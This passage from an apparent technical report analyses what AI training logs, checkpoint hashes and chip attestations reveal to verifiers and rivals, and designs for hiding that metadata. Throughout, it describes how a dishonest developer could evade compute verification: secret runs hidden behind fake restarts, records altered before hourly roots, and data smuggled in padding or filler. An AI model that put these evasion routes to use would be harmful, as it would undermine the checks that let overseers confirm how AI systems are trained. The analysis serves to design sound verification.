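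Even coarse counts of network traffic can show whether a cluster is training or answering users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* recorded byte counts every 15 seconds for traffic between two servers with two GPUs each. Averaged over five minutes, training traffic was about 1 GB per second, 100,000 times the inference traffic of about 10 kB per second. A training method that exchanges updates only every 500 steps reduced total training traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. If that run took about as long, its average traffic would still be roughly a thousand times that of inference.

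The same experiments produced a false alarm when loading a model onto the servers, before answering any questions, briefly exceeded the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, although the operator was following the rules. A Verifier that counted hashes from a tap would also have to allow for model loading. It is not yet known whether the gap is as large on clusters with thousands of GPUs.

### Recognising the type of model

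An Observer might also want to know what kind of model a developer is training. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic during federated learning, in which separate devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server. The devices were a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook.

The classifier had to recognise two older families of neural network, convolutional networks (common for images) and recurrent networks (common for sequences such as sensor readings). The researchers tested it on types of model it had seen in training and on traffic that included new types.

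| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, known types only | 98.5% | 100% |
| Recurrent networks, known types only | 100% | 96% |
| Convolutional networks, with new types | 85% | 100% |
| Recurrent networks, with new types | 100% | 80% |

When new types of network were included, about 15% of the alarms for convolutional networks were false. The experiment may also make the task look easier than it is, because the recurrent networks all trained on sequences, while the image datasets were used for the convolutional ones. The classifier may therefore have partly detected the data or the size of the updates instead of the type of network.

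The evidence on modern models is less favourable to the Observer. *FLINT* (2026) studied federated learning over 5G and found that coarse communication statistics taken from radio signals could not tell modern model families apart. A stream of checkpoint hashes contains even less detail and bears little relation to update size, which Shuvo and colleagues expected to be one of the main differences between types of model.

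In the same study, accuracy improved as the observation window grew from one minute to four, but began to fall after seven because the longer windows mixed several rounds of training with idle time. An Observer of a training log could make the same mistake by averaging over a month in which the developer changed its settings twice, so months of data help only if the Observer first divides the run into stages.

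### Public logs of web certificates

A public log of training commitments would have a close precedent in Certificate Transparency. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and in 2011 attackers obtained false certificates for Google's domains. Certificate companies now enter new certificates in public logs, so website owners can look for any they did not request. The logs use Merkle trees to prevent anyone from secretly changing old entries. Chrome has required all new certificates to be logged since April 2018.

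Anyone can also learn from the logs which websites exist, including ones their owners never advertised. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, counted the labels in the logged names. About 256,000 began with "dev" and 249,000 with "test", which suggests unfinished services, and 8.2 million began with "cpanel", the name of a control panel for websites. Guessing would have found few of these names, since only 16 of the 101,000 labels that one popular hacking tool tries appeared in the logs.

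Scheitle and colleagues also registered certificates for decoy websites and found that outsiders used the logs to scan them within minutes. In a larger test, described in *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis created 4,657 certificates over ten weeks. Each name included the time of creation and five random characters, so a visitor could hardly have found it except through the logs. The decoys received 1.5 million web requests, about 320 per certificate, from 31,898 addresses. Fewer than 2% of these addresses were also used by ordinary bots that scan the internet.

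The visitors also chose their targets by name. Kondracki and colleagues gave some decoys names that suggested administration pages or databases, and others names that resembled well-known brands. Login attempts on the first group came from more than twice as many addresses as those on the second. The researchers identified 105 malicious campaigns in total.

A public log of training commitments would probably attract automated watchers too, since reading it would take almost no resources. Some of these watchers would be intended. For example, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a log of model signatures and expect publishers to watch it for signatures they did not make. Rivals could read the same log, though they might find little at first. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on the Hugging Face website used its existing signing option.

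The watchers in the certificate experiments read names that were in plain text, so the experiments do not show that anyone can infer hidden facts from timing. They are most relevant to the readable parts of a training log, such as developers' names, model names and manifest labels. A label like "test" may seem harmless to the person who chooses it, but a rival may learn from it that a new model exists.

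A training log would also have far fewer entries than a certificate log, so a rival could examine all 400 commitments from a training run by hand. In March 2018, one certificate company alone was adding more than two million certificates a day, so watchers had to filter them automatically.

### Key directories and the leakage function

The key directories used in encrypted messaging can also leak metadata. A messaging service can keep its users' public keys in a hash tree and regularly publish the root, which lets users check that it has not handed out a false key in their name. In CONIKS, one such design, an observer could follow when a user's key changed, which might mean that the user had bought a new phone. SEEMless, a later design, defined this leakage formally and reduced it.

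A leakage function formally defines everything a system reveals. It takes the complete secret history as input and outputs the part that an Observer may learn. To prove that nothing else leaks, designers describe a simulator, a program that produces fake records from that output alone. If no Observer can distinguish the fake records from the real ones, the real ones reveal nothing beyond the leakage function's output.

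A checkpoint log can have a leakage function too. Suppose a developer sends a salted hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is ready. Let $D$ be the full history of the run, $t_i$ the arrival time of the $i$-th hash and $k_i$ a label for the key that signed it. For an Observer who receives $n$ hashes, the function is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{live}}(D) = \big((t_1,k_1),\,(t_2,k_2),\,\ldots,\,(t_n,k_n)\big)$$

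At each time $t_i$, the simulator sends 32 random bytes and signs them with a key of its own, which it reuses whenever the label repeats. Under the usual assumptions about hash functions, the Observer cannot distinguish a salted hash from 32 random bytes. The hash values therefore reveal nothing, and everything the Observer learns about the run comes from the times and the keys.

Other ways of committing have different functions. The table applies the same method to the designs described earlier.

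| How the developer commits | What the function contains |
|---|---|
| Salted hashes sent live | Arrival time and key of each hash |
| Hashes sent live without salts | The same, plus which checkpoints are identical and whether any file the Observer already has is among them |
| One salted root after training | Arrival time and key of the root |
| One salted root, then Merkle proofs that the Observer can see | The same, plus the time and length of each proof and the position of the checkpoint it concerns |

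The function can also be used to prove that some inferences are impossible. If two histories give the same output, no Observer can use the log to tell them apart. Suppose two runs, one on 4,096 chips and the other on 40,000, start together, last equally long, and save every three hours without a crash or a pause. Their outputs are identical, so the log cannot reveal which run is larger. A single crash that delays a checkpoint makes the outputs different, and the Observer can then start to estimate the number of chips from failures.

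CONIKS and checkpoint logs both let an Observer follow one identity over time, but a messaging key directory contains many users. If it publishes changes in batches, each change is mixed with those of other users. A developer's checkpoint log may contain only one run, so there are no entries from other runs to obscure it.

A leakage function also covers only the records. The function above lists the arrival times but not what someone could infer from them using a published failure rate or a list of the developer's chip purchases. A leakage function must also cover every record the Observer receives. If a chip vendor gave its attestation records to someone who already had the checkpoint hashes, that person could combine the outputs of two functions.

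## What an observer learns beyond public information

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites, their builders need permits, and their owners sometimes announce how much power they use. A rival therefore gains little from a log that reveals only this kind of information. Outsiders know much less about the work done inside the data centres.

### How outsiders measure a data centre

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI often estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. Researchers count the cooling units on a satellite image, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, they found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit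 document implied almost exactly the same figure.

The researchers then estimate how many chips that power could run. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 100 MW of power for computing equipment would supply about 69,000 H100s. If a site's chip type is undisclosed, the researchers infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

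Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 100,000 chips, that means an estimate between about 71,000 and 140,000, and a wrong guess about the type of chip would add to the error. Amazon's standard design is harder to judge because it has no obvious fans outside, and the researchers once got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook one kind of cooler for another. Epoch's database also covered only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in early November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%, so an Observer may have no public estimate for a given site.

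For the sites it does cover, public information can arrive earlier than any log, because a chip can't send an attestation report until it is installed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and projects 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028.

### Who uses the chips

The same entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret, and most leading developers don't own the chips they use. A site's capacity is also higher than the power it actually uses, which typically averages 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

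Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI first, with the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and a 90% range from 28% below that figure to 25% above it. OpenAI had disclosed its total power use, which made the estimate easier. For Google DeepMind, the range is wider, from 36% below to 61% above, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The estimates were published in September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe.

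Even an exact figure for a developer's total computing capacity would not show what the developer was working on. Epoch AI notes that the equivalent of one million H100s could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A rival that knew only the total could not tell one very large run from forty smaller ones.

| Fact | Public source | Precision and delay | What live logs would add |
|---|---|---|---|
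| Site capacity | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Usually within a factor of 1.4; expansions may be visible years ahead | A nearly exact count of monitored chips, but only once they are running |
| Chips in use | Estimates for each developer | Errors of about 10% to 60%; eight months late | Daily changes, and sometimes the size of a single run |
| Start date | Company announcements; the date a site opens | Depends on the company; an opening date shows only when training there became possible | The start to within one checkpoint interval |
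| Restarts | Technical papers from some developers | Exact for some runs, but published afterwards | Most restarts within hours |
| Number of projects | Released models and company statements | Misses secret and abandoned runs | A count that includes unreleased models, if keys, labels or timing separate the runs |
| Expected end date | Company announcements | Depends on the company, which may change its plans | A forecast if the planned length is known; otherwise confirmation a few days after the end |

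The comparison supports the hypothesis that public sources cover capacity better than allocation and timing, but mainly for individual runs. A developer's total use can be known nearly as well as a single site's capacity, as it is for OpenAI. The evidence on timing is also more limited, because it comes from scattered announcements and papers rather than a database with a stated error.

Developers sometimes publish more than a log could show. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gave the exact numbers of GPUs and interruptions, so a rival that had watched the run's restarts would have gained only an earlier and much rougher estimate of these figures.

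### When public information changes the inference

An Observer who knows that one run fills a whole site may learn nothing about the site's size from counting restarts. For Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, counting restarts would have overestimated the size by 67%. A satellite estimate with the error Epoch AI expects would usually have been closer.

But the Observer could reverse the calculation and use the public estimate of the cluster's size to work out how reliable the chips are. One failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of between 71,000 and 140,000 GPUs means one per 21,000 to 42,000 GPU-hours. Even the upper figure is worse than the 50,700 for Llama 3. The public estimate therefore made the restart times more informative, though the developer might have thought they revealed nothing new because its cluster was already famous.

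Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If checkpoint commitments from a training run there showed when it restarted, a foreign government could estimate how often Ascend chips fail at scale. A government deciding whether to restrict exports of rival chips to China would value that figure more than another estimate of the site's size.

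### What European law already requires

Regulators may already have some facts that the public lacks. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will require more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins and report it to two significant figures. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

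The Commission should therefore hear about a large run around the time it starts, or earlier, but not necessarily about a smaller one. If its 4,096 chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the fifty-day run would perform about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. Live checkpoint hashes would reveal that run as easily as a larger one.

Developers also have to keep technical documentation, and they can meet this duty by following the EU's code of practice. The code's *Model Documentation Form* sets a different level of detail for each recipient. The Commission's AI Office can request precise figures, while national authorities get coarser ones for most items.

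| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as one to three months | Not included |
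| Computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |

The AI Office can divide chip-days by days to get the average number of chips. For the fifty-day run, the developer could report 200,000 chip-days and 50 days, which gives 4,000 chips, or about 2,700 to 5,600 after allowing for rounding. Estimating the number of chips from ten restarts gives nearly the same range, even with the right failure rate, so a restart count that small would add little for a regulator that has the completed form.

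The energy figure would let national authorities partly recover the detail that their coarser ranges hide. At 1.45 kW per chip, the run would use about 7,100 MWh. An authority that guessed the chip type could convert this to roughly 200,000 chip-days and then estimate the computation. The guess might be wrong, since Nvidia's newer GB200 chips need only about 57% as much power for the same peak speed, and chips rarely draw their full power. But the estimate would still usually be off by much less than a factor of ten. Anyone who sets levels of detail for a verification agreement would have to check the items together, because one precise figure can reveal what another was rounded to hide.

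Legal disclosures can also make logs more revealing. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission of a model that will take $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a Verifier with access to the notice learns from snapshot hashes that 10,000 H100s are training it. Combining the two figures, the Verifier can estimate that the work will take about 67 days at 40% of peak speed. With only a public estimate of the number of chips, the range would be 48 to 93 days. The main run could finish sooner, because the total may include later stages of training.

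### The case for showing the Verifier

Some of these facts are exactly what a Verifier has to establish. Baker and colleagues include among the goals of verification a check that the use of known data centres is accounted for. This is called compute accounting, and it means comparing the work a developer has declared with the work its chips could have done. If a site has $N$ chips for $T$ days and each declared job $j$ uses $n_j$ chips for $t_j$ days, the unexplained work in chip-days is

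$$U = NT - \sum_j n_j t_j - L$$

where $L$ is the time that chips spend idle or lose to breakdowns. The Verifier needs the number of chips, the number of jobs and the length of each one. It also has to know something about restarts, because a dishonest Prover could blame missing work on breakdowns.

For example, a site with 100,000 H100s has three million chip-days available over 30 days. If the Prover declares jobs that add up to 2.2 million and explains another 200,000 as idle or lost time, 600,000 chip-days are unaccounted for. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for two secret runs of $10^{25}$ operations each.

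Public information could not expose this, because the result depends on how many chips the site has. With 71,000 chips, the site could not have done all the declared work, while with 140,000 chips, it would have 1.8 million unexplained chip-days. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods. The check requires the number of active chips, so a Prover that withheld it on grounds of secrecy would be refusing the check.

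But the argument doesn't justify everything a live log reveals. Monthly totals are enough for this calculation, and the Verifier doesn't need to know that a run paused for nine hours on 21 March or when the finished model will go on sale. The Verifier needs records promptly only under some rules, such as a cap on the size of a run.

### The case for keeping the same facts secret

Competitors already try to estimate each other's computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, around three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggested a much larger gap. Anthropic might have used cheaper chips or added capacity late in the year, but a live count of its active chips would have answered much of the question.

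Timing would probably be even more valuable to a competitor. A developer that knew a rival's largest run had just ended could bring forward its own launch, cut prices before the new model appeared, or try to sign customers to long contracts, all without knowing anything about the model's design. Acting on a false prediction would be costly, so the developer would also have good reason to want hourly records instead of scattered announcements.

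*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes similar fears among governments that others could exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Logs could show that a country had moved most of its chips to one project, or that its largest cluster kept breaking down. Another state might respond by speeding up its own programme or tightening export controls.

But Harack also argues that peace depends on credible information, such as evidence that a country has not turned civilian AI resources to military use. A log showing many ordinary jobs could reassure a rival state, and a log showing one huge unexplained run could alarm it, though neither would prove what the models were for.

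### How the value changes with time

A prediction of a launch loses its value when the product appears. Old chip counts also lose much of their value, because capacity grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled during 2025, so a count from the start of that year would have been a quarter of the true figure by the end. A rival could still extrapolate from a series of old counts, and a failure rate stays useful while the same generation of chips is in service.

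| Observer | Most useful at once | Still useful a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Warning that a run is close to a limit | Chip-days that no declared job explains |
| Rival developer | The end of a run, as a sign of a coming launch | How many chips an earlier model needed |
| Rival state | A sudden move of chips to one project | The growth of the programme and the reliability of its chips |
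| Chip vendor | How fully a customer uses its chips, as a clue to its next order | Little beyond its own sales and repair records |
| Reader of a public log | The start of an unannounced run | A check on what the developer later said about it |

The case for treating metadata as agreed disclosure is therefore strongest for monthly chip-days and the length of each declared job, when only the Verifier receives them. It is weakest for hourly records in a public log, because competitors learn the timing immediately and the public could check most claims just as well a year later. Under a cap on training runs, the Verifier also has good reason to receive live data, but competitors and chip vendors do not.

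An agreement could follow the European form and specify how precisely each recipient may know each fact. The form also limits requests to what is strictly necessary for the regulator's task and places what regulators receive under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. A verification agreement would have to extend the same confidentiality to anything the Verifier inferred from live hashes.

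## Ways to hide the metadata and what they cost verification

Confidentiality rules protect a developer only if the recipient obeys them. Records that look the same whatever the chips are doing give stronger protection, because neither the Verifier nor an eavesdropper can infer anything about the chips' activity from them, even by counting them. But every method of hiding metadata also takes some evidence away from the Verifier.

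### One root an hour

Take a site with 1,024 servers of eight chips each. Every hour, on the hour, it sends the Verifier one 32-byte Merkle root, whether or not anything ran. The tree always has 1,024 leaves, one for each server. If a server was training, the developer collects its records for that hour, including the job number, the steps completed, any restarts and the hashes of any checkpoint files. It then hashes them with a fresh salt $r$. If the server was idle, the developer makes a dummy leaf by hashing the word "idle" with another fresh salt $r'$:

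$$\ell_{\text{real}} = H(r \,\|\, \text{records}), \qquad \ell_{\text{dummy}} = H(r' \,\|\, \text{idle})$$

Nobody can tell the two kinds of leaf apart without the salts. The proof that a leaf belongs to the tree always contains ten hashes, or 320 bytes, because a tree of 1,024 leaves has ten levels.

Arms control researchers have proposed a similar tree. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) describes how a state such as North Korea could declare its nuclear sites in stages. Every pair of coordinates in the country has its own leaf, which commits either to information about a site or to nothing. At first, the state publishes only the root. If an inspector later asks about a place, the state has to show either a declared site or an empty leaf. A Verifier could likewise ask what server 37 was doing at 14:00.

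The salts on the dummies are essential. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018) describes sparse Merkle trees, in which almost all nodes have the same default value. Enormous trees therefore take little computation, but anyone can compute the default values. Suppose servers 513 to 1,024 were idle and their leaves had no salt. A proof for server 1 would include the hash of that whole half of the tree, and an Observer would recognise that half as empty.

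With salts, the leakage function for this design is very short. If $k$ is the site's key and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the hours at which it had to report, then for any history $D$ of the site

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hourly}}(D) = (k,\; t_1,\ldots,t_n,\; 1{,}024)$$

Nothing on the right depends on what the chips did, so the roots don't reveal restarts, the checkpoint interval or the number of projects. An Observer still learns that the site exists and has at most 1,024 servers. A tree with 65,536 leaves would hide the capacity better and lengthen each proof to only 512 bytes, though satellite images may reveal the capacity anyway. The machine that sends the roots also needs its own backup power, since a missing root would reveal a power failure.

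A developer could instead keep sending live hashes and add false gaps that look like restarts. Cankaya and colleagues suggest something similar for a chatbot's connections, with a device that filters the traffic and injects realistic fake failures. They want to stop a Prover from signalling through failures, but fake restarts would also confuse an Observer who counts them. The fifty-day run on 4,096 chips has about 98 real restarts, so 98 fake ones would double the estimate of its size. But an Observer who knew the average rate of fake restarts could subtract the expected number, and the counting error would rise only from 10% to 14%. A dishonest Prover could also blame missing chip time on the fake breakdowns. The fixed schedule hides more and doesn't provide that excuse.

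### What the delay costs

A live hash fixes a record as soon as it arrives, but with hourly roots the developer can change its records until the hour ends. If an inspector arrives unannounced at 09:10, a dishonest developer has fifty minutes to replace the past ten minutes of records with a description of a permitted job, and the 10:00 root will commit only to the new version.

A local append-only log can partly repair this. Whenever a server produces a record $c_i$, a logging device at the site adds it to a chain:

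$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

Changing an old record would change every later value in the chain. This log has to be on a device that the Verifier trusts and the developer cannot rewrite, because on its own computer the developer could recompute the whole chain in moments before the hour ended. The device could sign the chain's latest value and place it in the hourly tree. It still cannot log a record that the developer never gave it.

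The device should also log when each record arrives, because hourly roots hide timing from the Verifier as well. If a dishonest Prover used Berghoff's trick to fit twenty minutes of extra training between two checkpoints, a live interval would grow from 60 minutes to 80, but the hourly roots would look the same. The secure environment can check the logged arrival times without sending them to anyone.

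A developer might ask for a period longer than an hour. The table shows how much work 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do between two roots.

| Time between roots | Operations between roots | Share of a cap of $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.14% |
| One day | $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.5% |
| One week | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 24% |
| Thirty days | $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ | 104% |

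With monthly roots, a developer could exceed the cap before it had committed to any record of the run. Hourly or daily roots would be frequent enough, but they don't show how much computation a job has used. To warn the Verifier, the secure environment would have to open the leaves every day, add up the operations for each job and report whether any job had passed the cap.

### When the Verifier opens a dummy

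The developer must be able to prove that a dummy record is a dummy, or it could call any embarrassing record a dummy and refuse to open it. To prove it, the developer only has to reveal the salt, which the Verifier hashes with the word "idle" to check the record. But this proves only that the developer claimed the server was idle. To test that claim, the Verifier needs other evidence, such as the chip's own log of snapshots or the hashes from a network tap.

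If the Verifier sees the opened leaves, its challenges also show it roughly how busy the site is. Suppose it opens 100 leaves chosen at random and 60 are real. It can then estimate that about 60% of the servers are in use, with a standard error of about five percentage points, or 50 servers. If it opened 100 leaves a day for a month, the standard error would fall below one point. A rise from 60% to 80% would probably be visible in the samples from two successive days.

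The secure environment can prevent this by opening the leaves itself and not reporting which were dummies. Cankaya's design already allows this, because a clean audit can return just the list of challenged hashes. At least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, would produce the result and all have to agree on it.

The time of the verdict must not depend on whether the challenged leaf is a dummy either. The environment can check an idle leaf in moments, but might need 96 hours to repeat a stretch of training. If it released every verdict exactly a week after the challenge, the Verifier could not tell the two cases apart. But the Verifier would wait three days longer than necessary for the result of a 96-hour check, and a developer that had broken the rules could keep training in the meantime.

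Dummies also use up challenges. The Verifier needs about 75 challenges to check 45 real records if 60% of the leaves are real, and about 900 if only 5% are. The environment could avoid this by opening every leaf, discarding the dummies and drawing its sample from the real records. The number of repeated stretches could then stay the same from week to week if the environment repeated old ones when a site had been idle.

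### What cryptocurrency exchanges have tried

Cryptocurrency exchanges face a related problem when they try to show that they have counted everything they owe customers without revealing who the customers are or how much each one has. Interest in such proofs grew after the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original scheme leaked the size of the customer database and some individual balances. Many exchanges, including Kraken, refused to use it and hired trusted auditors instead. This suggests that leaks can drive users away from a verification scheme, although the exchanges may have objected more to the leaked balances than to the leaked size.

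Later schemes use the same remedies as the hourly tree. Chalkias and colleagues describe padding with fake zero-balance accounts. In *Short Privacy-Preserving Proofs of Liabilities*, proof length depends on an upper limit on the number of customers instead of the actual number.

Some exchanges also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. According to *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026), Binance puts its customers' balances in an ordinary Merkle tree and proves in zero knowledge that they add up to the declared total. The proof reportedly takes a 32-core machine about a minute per 700 customers. At that speed, a proof for 1,024 servers would take about 90 seconds, so a developer could prove its total chip-hours every hour without revealing which servers were busy.

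The comparison fails when the Prover wants to cheat. Chalkias and colleagues limit their proposal to cases in which the company has no reason to overstate its total, such as an exchange reporting its debts. But a developer with a secret training run has a reason to overstate its declared work, because it could add the secret chip-hours to a permitted job and the total would still be right.

To expose this, the Verifier has to check the training, and doing that in zero knowledge is still far too slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. One training step in the earlier examples processes about 16.8 million tokens. If proving time grew in proportion, proving the forward pass alone would take 76 chip-days for one step. Zero-knowledge proofs could therefore hide the dummies in a count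 of chip-hours, but the training would still have to be repeated in a secure environment.

### Re-timing at a network tap

Network taps can produce thousands or millions of hashes a second, so their designers have to control the timing more finely. In the designs by Cankaya and his colleagues, a passive splitter lets the Prover check each hash that leaves a tap, and a device the Prover controls re-times it. That device turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. It then sends the hash on in a batch, on a schedule or after a random delay. A second splitter copies the re-timed signal back to the Verifier's processor, which confirms that the Prover did not change or drop a hash.

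Fixed timing for the data centre's own traffic also helps the Verifier. If a Prover could choose how many packets left in each 10-millisecond window, it could hide up to 19 bits per window.

Re-timing spreads out a burst of hashes but does not change their number. If the re-timing device released only 1,000 hashes a second, the 4.2 million from the earlier checkpoint upload would take 70 minutes to send instead of two. On a quiet training cluster, an Observer would still see when the upload began and could estimate its size. To hide the upload, the device would have to send 1,000 hashes every second all year, most of them filler.

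Filler creates a new danger for both sides. If the Verifier's tap generated random values as filler, it could hide stolen data in them. A tap that sent 1,000 such values a second, each 32 bytes long, could leak the 16-bit weights of a 405-billion-parameter model in about ten months. The Prover could hide the results of a secret job in random filler traffic if it supplied that traffic for the tap to hash.

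Neither side should therefore control the filler alone. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for other random values in their design, and it would also work for filler. Each side's device chooses a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so neither side can choose the result. Both devices can then check every filler value. The Verifier's staff outside the data centre still could not recognise the filler, provided only the hashes leave the site.

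The tap could reduce the amount of data by collecting its hashes for one second in a hash tree, filling the empty leaves with dummies and sending only the root. The chatbot cluster in the earlier examples produces 1.33 million hashes a second, which fit in a tree with about 2.1 million leaves. The Verifier would store about 1 GB of roots a year instead of 1.3 petabytes of hashes, and a proof that a hash is in the tree would contain 21 hashes. A challenge could still cover as few as 150 of the 200 million frames sent in that second.

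The Prover would have to recompute the leaves from stored traffic when the Verifier issued a challenge. It has to store the traffic anyway, which Cankaya and colleagues put at up to 1,260 petabytes a year for this cluster. The greater drawback is that building trees would add logic to the taps. Cankaya and colleagues want taps to have as little logic as possible, because a simple device is easier to check and harder to attack.

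### Padding files

Fixed timing does not hide the size of a checkpoint that leaves the site, for example for a backup. The developer can hide it by adding filler before encryption. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) proposes a padding rule called Padmé, which rounds a file's length up to a number with only a few significant binary digits. For a length of $L$ bytes, the rule is

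$$E = \lfloor \log_2 L \rfloor, \qquad S = \lfloor \log_2 E \rfloor + 1$$

and the last $E-S$ binary digits of the padded length must be zero. The filler never adds more than 12%, and the largest possible addition shrinks to roughly $1/(2\log_2 L)$ for large files.

Padmé worked well on ordinary files. Among 56,517 Ubuntu software packages, 83% had a unique size, which would let an eavesdropper recognise them. After padding, only 3% did. For 191,250 YouTube videos, the share fell from 87% to 3%. Padmé increased the average file size by about 3%, while rounding every size up to the next power of two increased it by about 45%.

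Padmé would do little to hide the size of a large checkpoint. For a file of 5.67 TB, $E$ is 42 and $S$ is 6, so the last 36 binary digits of the size must be zero and the allowed sizes are about 69 GB apart. The table compares Padmé with coarser rules and assumes that the Observer knows the checkpoint uses 14 bytes per parameter.

| Padding rule | Padded size | Added to the file | Parameters the Observer would infer |
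|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 TB | Nothing | 405 billion |
| Padmé | 5.70 TB | 0.6% | 403 to 407 billion |
| Next power of two | 8.80 TB | 55% | 314 to 628 billion |
| 10 TB for every checkpoint | 10 TB | 76% | At most 714 billion |

The experiments tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which of many known files someone had sent. A rival instead wants to know the size of one unknown model, and an error of 1% hardly matters for that, so developers would need one of the coarser rules.

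Random padding would not help for long, because an Observer can compare many files. If a developer added a random amount of up to 50% to each of 400 checkpoints of equal size, the smallest padded file would typically be only about 0.1% larger than the original checkpoint. The paper that introduced Padmé excludes random padding partly for this reason.

The extra storage is affordable. Padding each of 400 checkpoints to 8.80 TB adds about 1,250 TB, which would cost about €22,500 at the price Cankaya and colleagues assume (€500 for a 28 TB hard drive). Uploads would also take 55% longer. Copies that never leave the site don't need padding.

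Padding hurts the Verifier more than the developer, because the Verifier can no longer use file size to check whether a model is larger than declared. The developer could also hide data in the filler. A checkpoint padded from 5.67 to 8.80 TB contains 3.1 TB of filler, enough space for three copies of the same model's 16-bit weights or for a secret model that the developer wanted to move elsewhere. An agreement could require the filler to be all zeros before encryption, and the secure environment could check this on a sample of the files.

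### Attestation without a live trail

The hourly root would be of little use if 4,096 chips sent their attestation reports to the Verifier at 08:30 on the day a run began, so the reports need similar protection. A developer could combine several methods to provide it.

| Method | What it hides | Delay or cost | Violation that becomes harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own server checks the reports | Chip identities and times of checks, from the vendor | News of a withdrawn certificate arrives late | Fake reports signed with a stolen chip key |
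| One combined report per site each day | Restarts, updates and individual chips, from the Verifier | Up to a day's delay, and a server that both sides can check | Doctored firmware on a small share of the chips |
| Anonymous signatures | Which chip signed a report | More complex cryptography and withdrawal of keys | One chip counted twice, or moved secretly to another site |

Local checking hides little if the server asks the vendor about each certificate, as described earlier. The server could instead download the vendor's complete list of withdrawn certificates on a fixed schedule, if the vendor offered one. With a weekly download, someone who had stolen a chip's key could use it for up to a week after the vendor withdrew the certificate. A daily download would shorten that period to a day without revealing anything more about when the chips were working.

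For a combined report, a server at the site would put the attestation reports from all 100,000 chips in a tree. Each day it would send the Verifier the root and a statement that every report was valid. The secure environment would then check a random sample. By Cankaya's figures, 1,000 checks without a fault show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.3% of the records are faulty. About 300 chips could still have doctored firmware, which the Verifier could have found by reading every report. Whether this matters depends on the size of the training runs the rule forbids. At 40% of peak speed, 300 H100s would take about 2.6 years to perform $10^{25}$ operations, but they could finish a much smaller forbidden run within weeks.

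The daily report must cover every chip, whether or not it has restarted. If a server must attest before receiving a decryption key, the local server can check the attestation immediately and include the result in the daily report.

Anonymous signatures prove that a report came from some genuine chip without showing which one. Used alone, they would let a Prover count the same chip many times. A common remedy is to have each chip derive a tag from its secret key and the current month, so that all its reports in one month carry the same tag and the tag changes the next month. The Verifier could then count the chips at a site each month without following any of them from month to month. This would be a serious weakness in an agreement meant to stop smuggling, because if 500 chips disappeared from one site in May and 500 appeared at another in June, the Verifier could not tell whether they were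 the same chips.

### Delayed release

A developer can also commit to its records now and reveal them later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) traces this use of commitments in arms control back to 1990, when Richard Garwin proposed them for declarations of NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Later proposals use commitments and blockchains to release treaty declarations in phases.

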